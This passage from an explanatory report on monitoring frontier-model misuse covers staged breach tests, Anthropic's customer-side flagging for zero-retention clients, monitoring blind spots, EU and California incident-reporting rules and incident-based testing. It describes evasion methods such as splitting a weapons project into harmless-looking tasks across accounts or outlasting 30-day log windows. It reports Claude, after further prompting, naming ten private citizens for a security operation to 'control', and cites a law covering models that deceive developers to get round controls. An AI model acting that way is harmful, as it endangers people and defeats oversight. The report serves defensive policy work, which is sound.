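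The developer can also stage breaches before release. Staff could run 100 simulated operations through ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team, then record how many the team finds and how quickly. This directly measures how well the monitoring works, but only against methods the staff think of.

### Privacy and zero data retention

To find a pattern across several weeks, someone has to keep several weeks of conversations. Many banks, hospitals and law firms don't want an AI company to do that. Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers could use all its public models with zero data retention. Anthropic could still check each exchange as it happened, and it kept the classifier results, but without the text it was hard to investigate a flag or connect it to earlier ones.

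When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it required these customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use the new model. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The company argued that the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen login details are hard to detect without looking for unusual behaviour over time.

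Regulated firms objected. Some have to tell all their own clients about every company that holds their data, and strict rules govern who may read material such as privileged legal advice or reports on drug safety. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a compromise in September, which it describes in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It works as follows:

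1. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or for stolen login details.
3. If they find something, they send the flag to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff review it, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

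OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

This arrangement works well for an honest customer. A bank, for example, wants to know if a thief is using its key or an employee is planning an attack, and its staff may already have permission to read the logs. It also needs enough people to handle the alerts (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). The bank can test the process before relying on it by simulating a stolen key and timing its team's response.

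The arrangement is much weaker if the customer itself breaks the rules. The chikungunya platform used zero data retention to hide its requests, and a flag sent to such an operator would only prompt it to change its methods. When Anthropic announced the system, it didn't explain what it would do if a customer ignored a flag, or whether it could connect suspicious activity across customers. Anthropic should therefore choose eligible customers carefully and require them to report confirmed misuse.

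Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. In the meantime, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without the monitoring across sessions that it considers necessary.

With a 30-day retention window, investigators who discover an operation 45 days after it began will have lost the first 15 days of conversations. A patient attacker could also spread a task over several months, so that the logs never contain all of it at once. Longer retention would help with both problems, but it would also expose more private material if someone stole the logs.

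### Where the developer can't monitor

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without sending anything to the developer. The same is true when a customer hosts a model on its own servers, unless the contract requires it to share logs. The customer can monitor its own staff, but the developer has to trust what the customer reports.

Classified use can be equally closed, as it was for Anthropic with Claude Gov. A breach in such a system might become known only through the customer, a leak or the effects of the breach.

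Users can also move between systems that a developer can monitor and systems that it can't. Anthropic found a Chinese researcher using Claude to build software for selecting air-defence targets while running another model on an internal network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse isn't always limited to one model, so each company may have records of only part of an operation. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing account details and methods, but this doesn't cover models running on private computers.

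### Duties to report serious incidents

Threat reports like these are largely voluntary. Legal duties to report incidents are narrower and depend mostly on harm rather than on whether someone crossed a declared boundary.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the initial report:

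- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which will matter mainly once the postponed rules for those systems apply.

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

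- tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The fake research institute would probably not trigger either law. The drone project might not either, since Anthropic reported no casualties, although the team had broken two of its most important rules. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. A company that takes 30 days to notice an incident can report it 45 days after it happened and still meet California's 15-day deadline. Companies that monitor less will also usually find fewer incidents to report.

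### Using incidents to test the next release

Developers can turn each discovered breach into a test for the next version. It is better to keep the method and change the content than to replay the original conversations, which may contain private data and wording that the next model has already learned to refuse. To imitate the drone team, for example, testers could divide a fictional weapons project into 50 harmless-looking programming tasks, spread them over several accounts, and record how many the model completes before a monitor connects them.

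Anthropic has already used some of its findings this way. It recently launched classifiers to block work on high-yield explosives and weapons, and it uses its investigations to improve its safeguards more generally. Its study of the 832 banned accounts led it to extend the probes that look for high-risk behaviour. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". Testers could check for this by measuring how often a model still refuses after five or ten attempts to reword a request.

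Tests based only on breaches that monitoring caught leave out the breaches it missed, a weakness shared by detector tests that use only banned accounts. Operations discovered through outside tips are therefore especially useful test cases, because the developer's own monitors hadn't found them.
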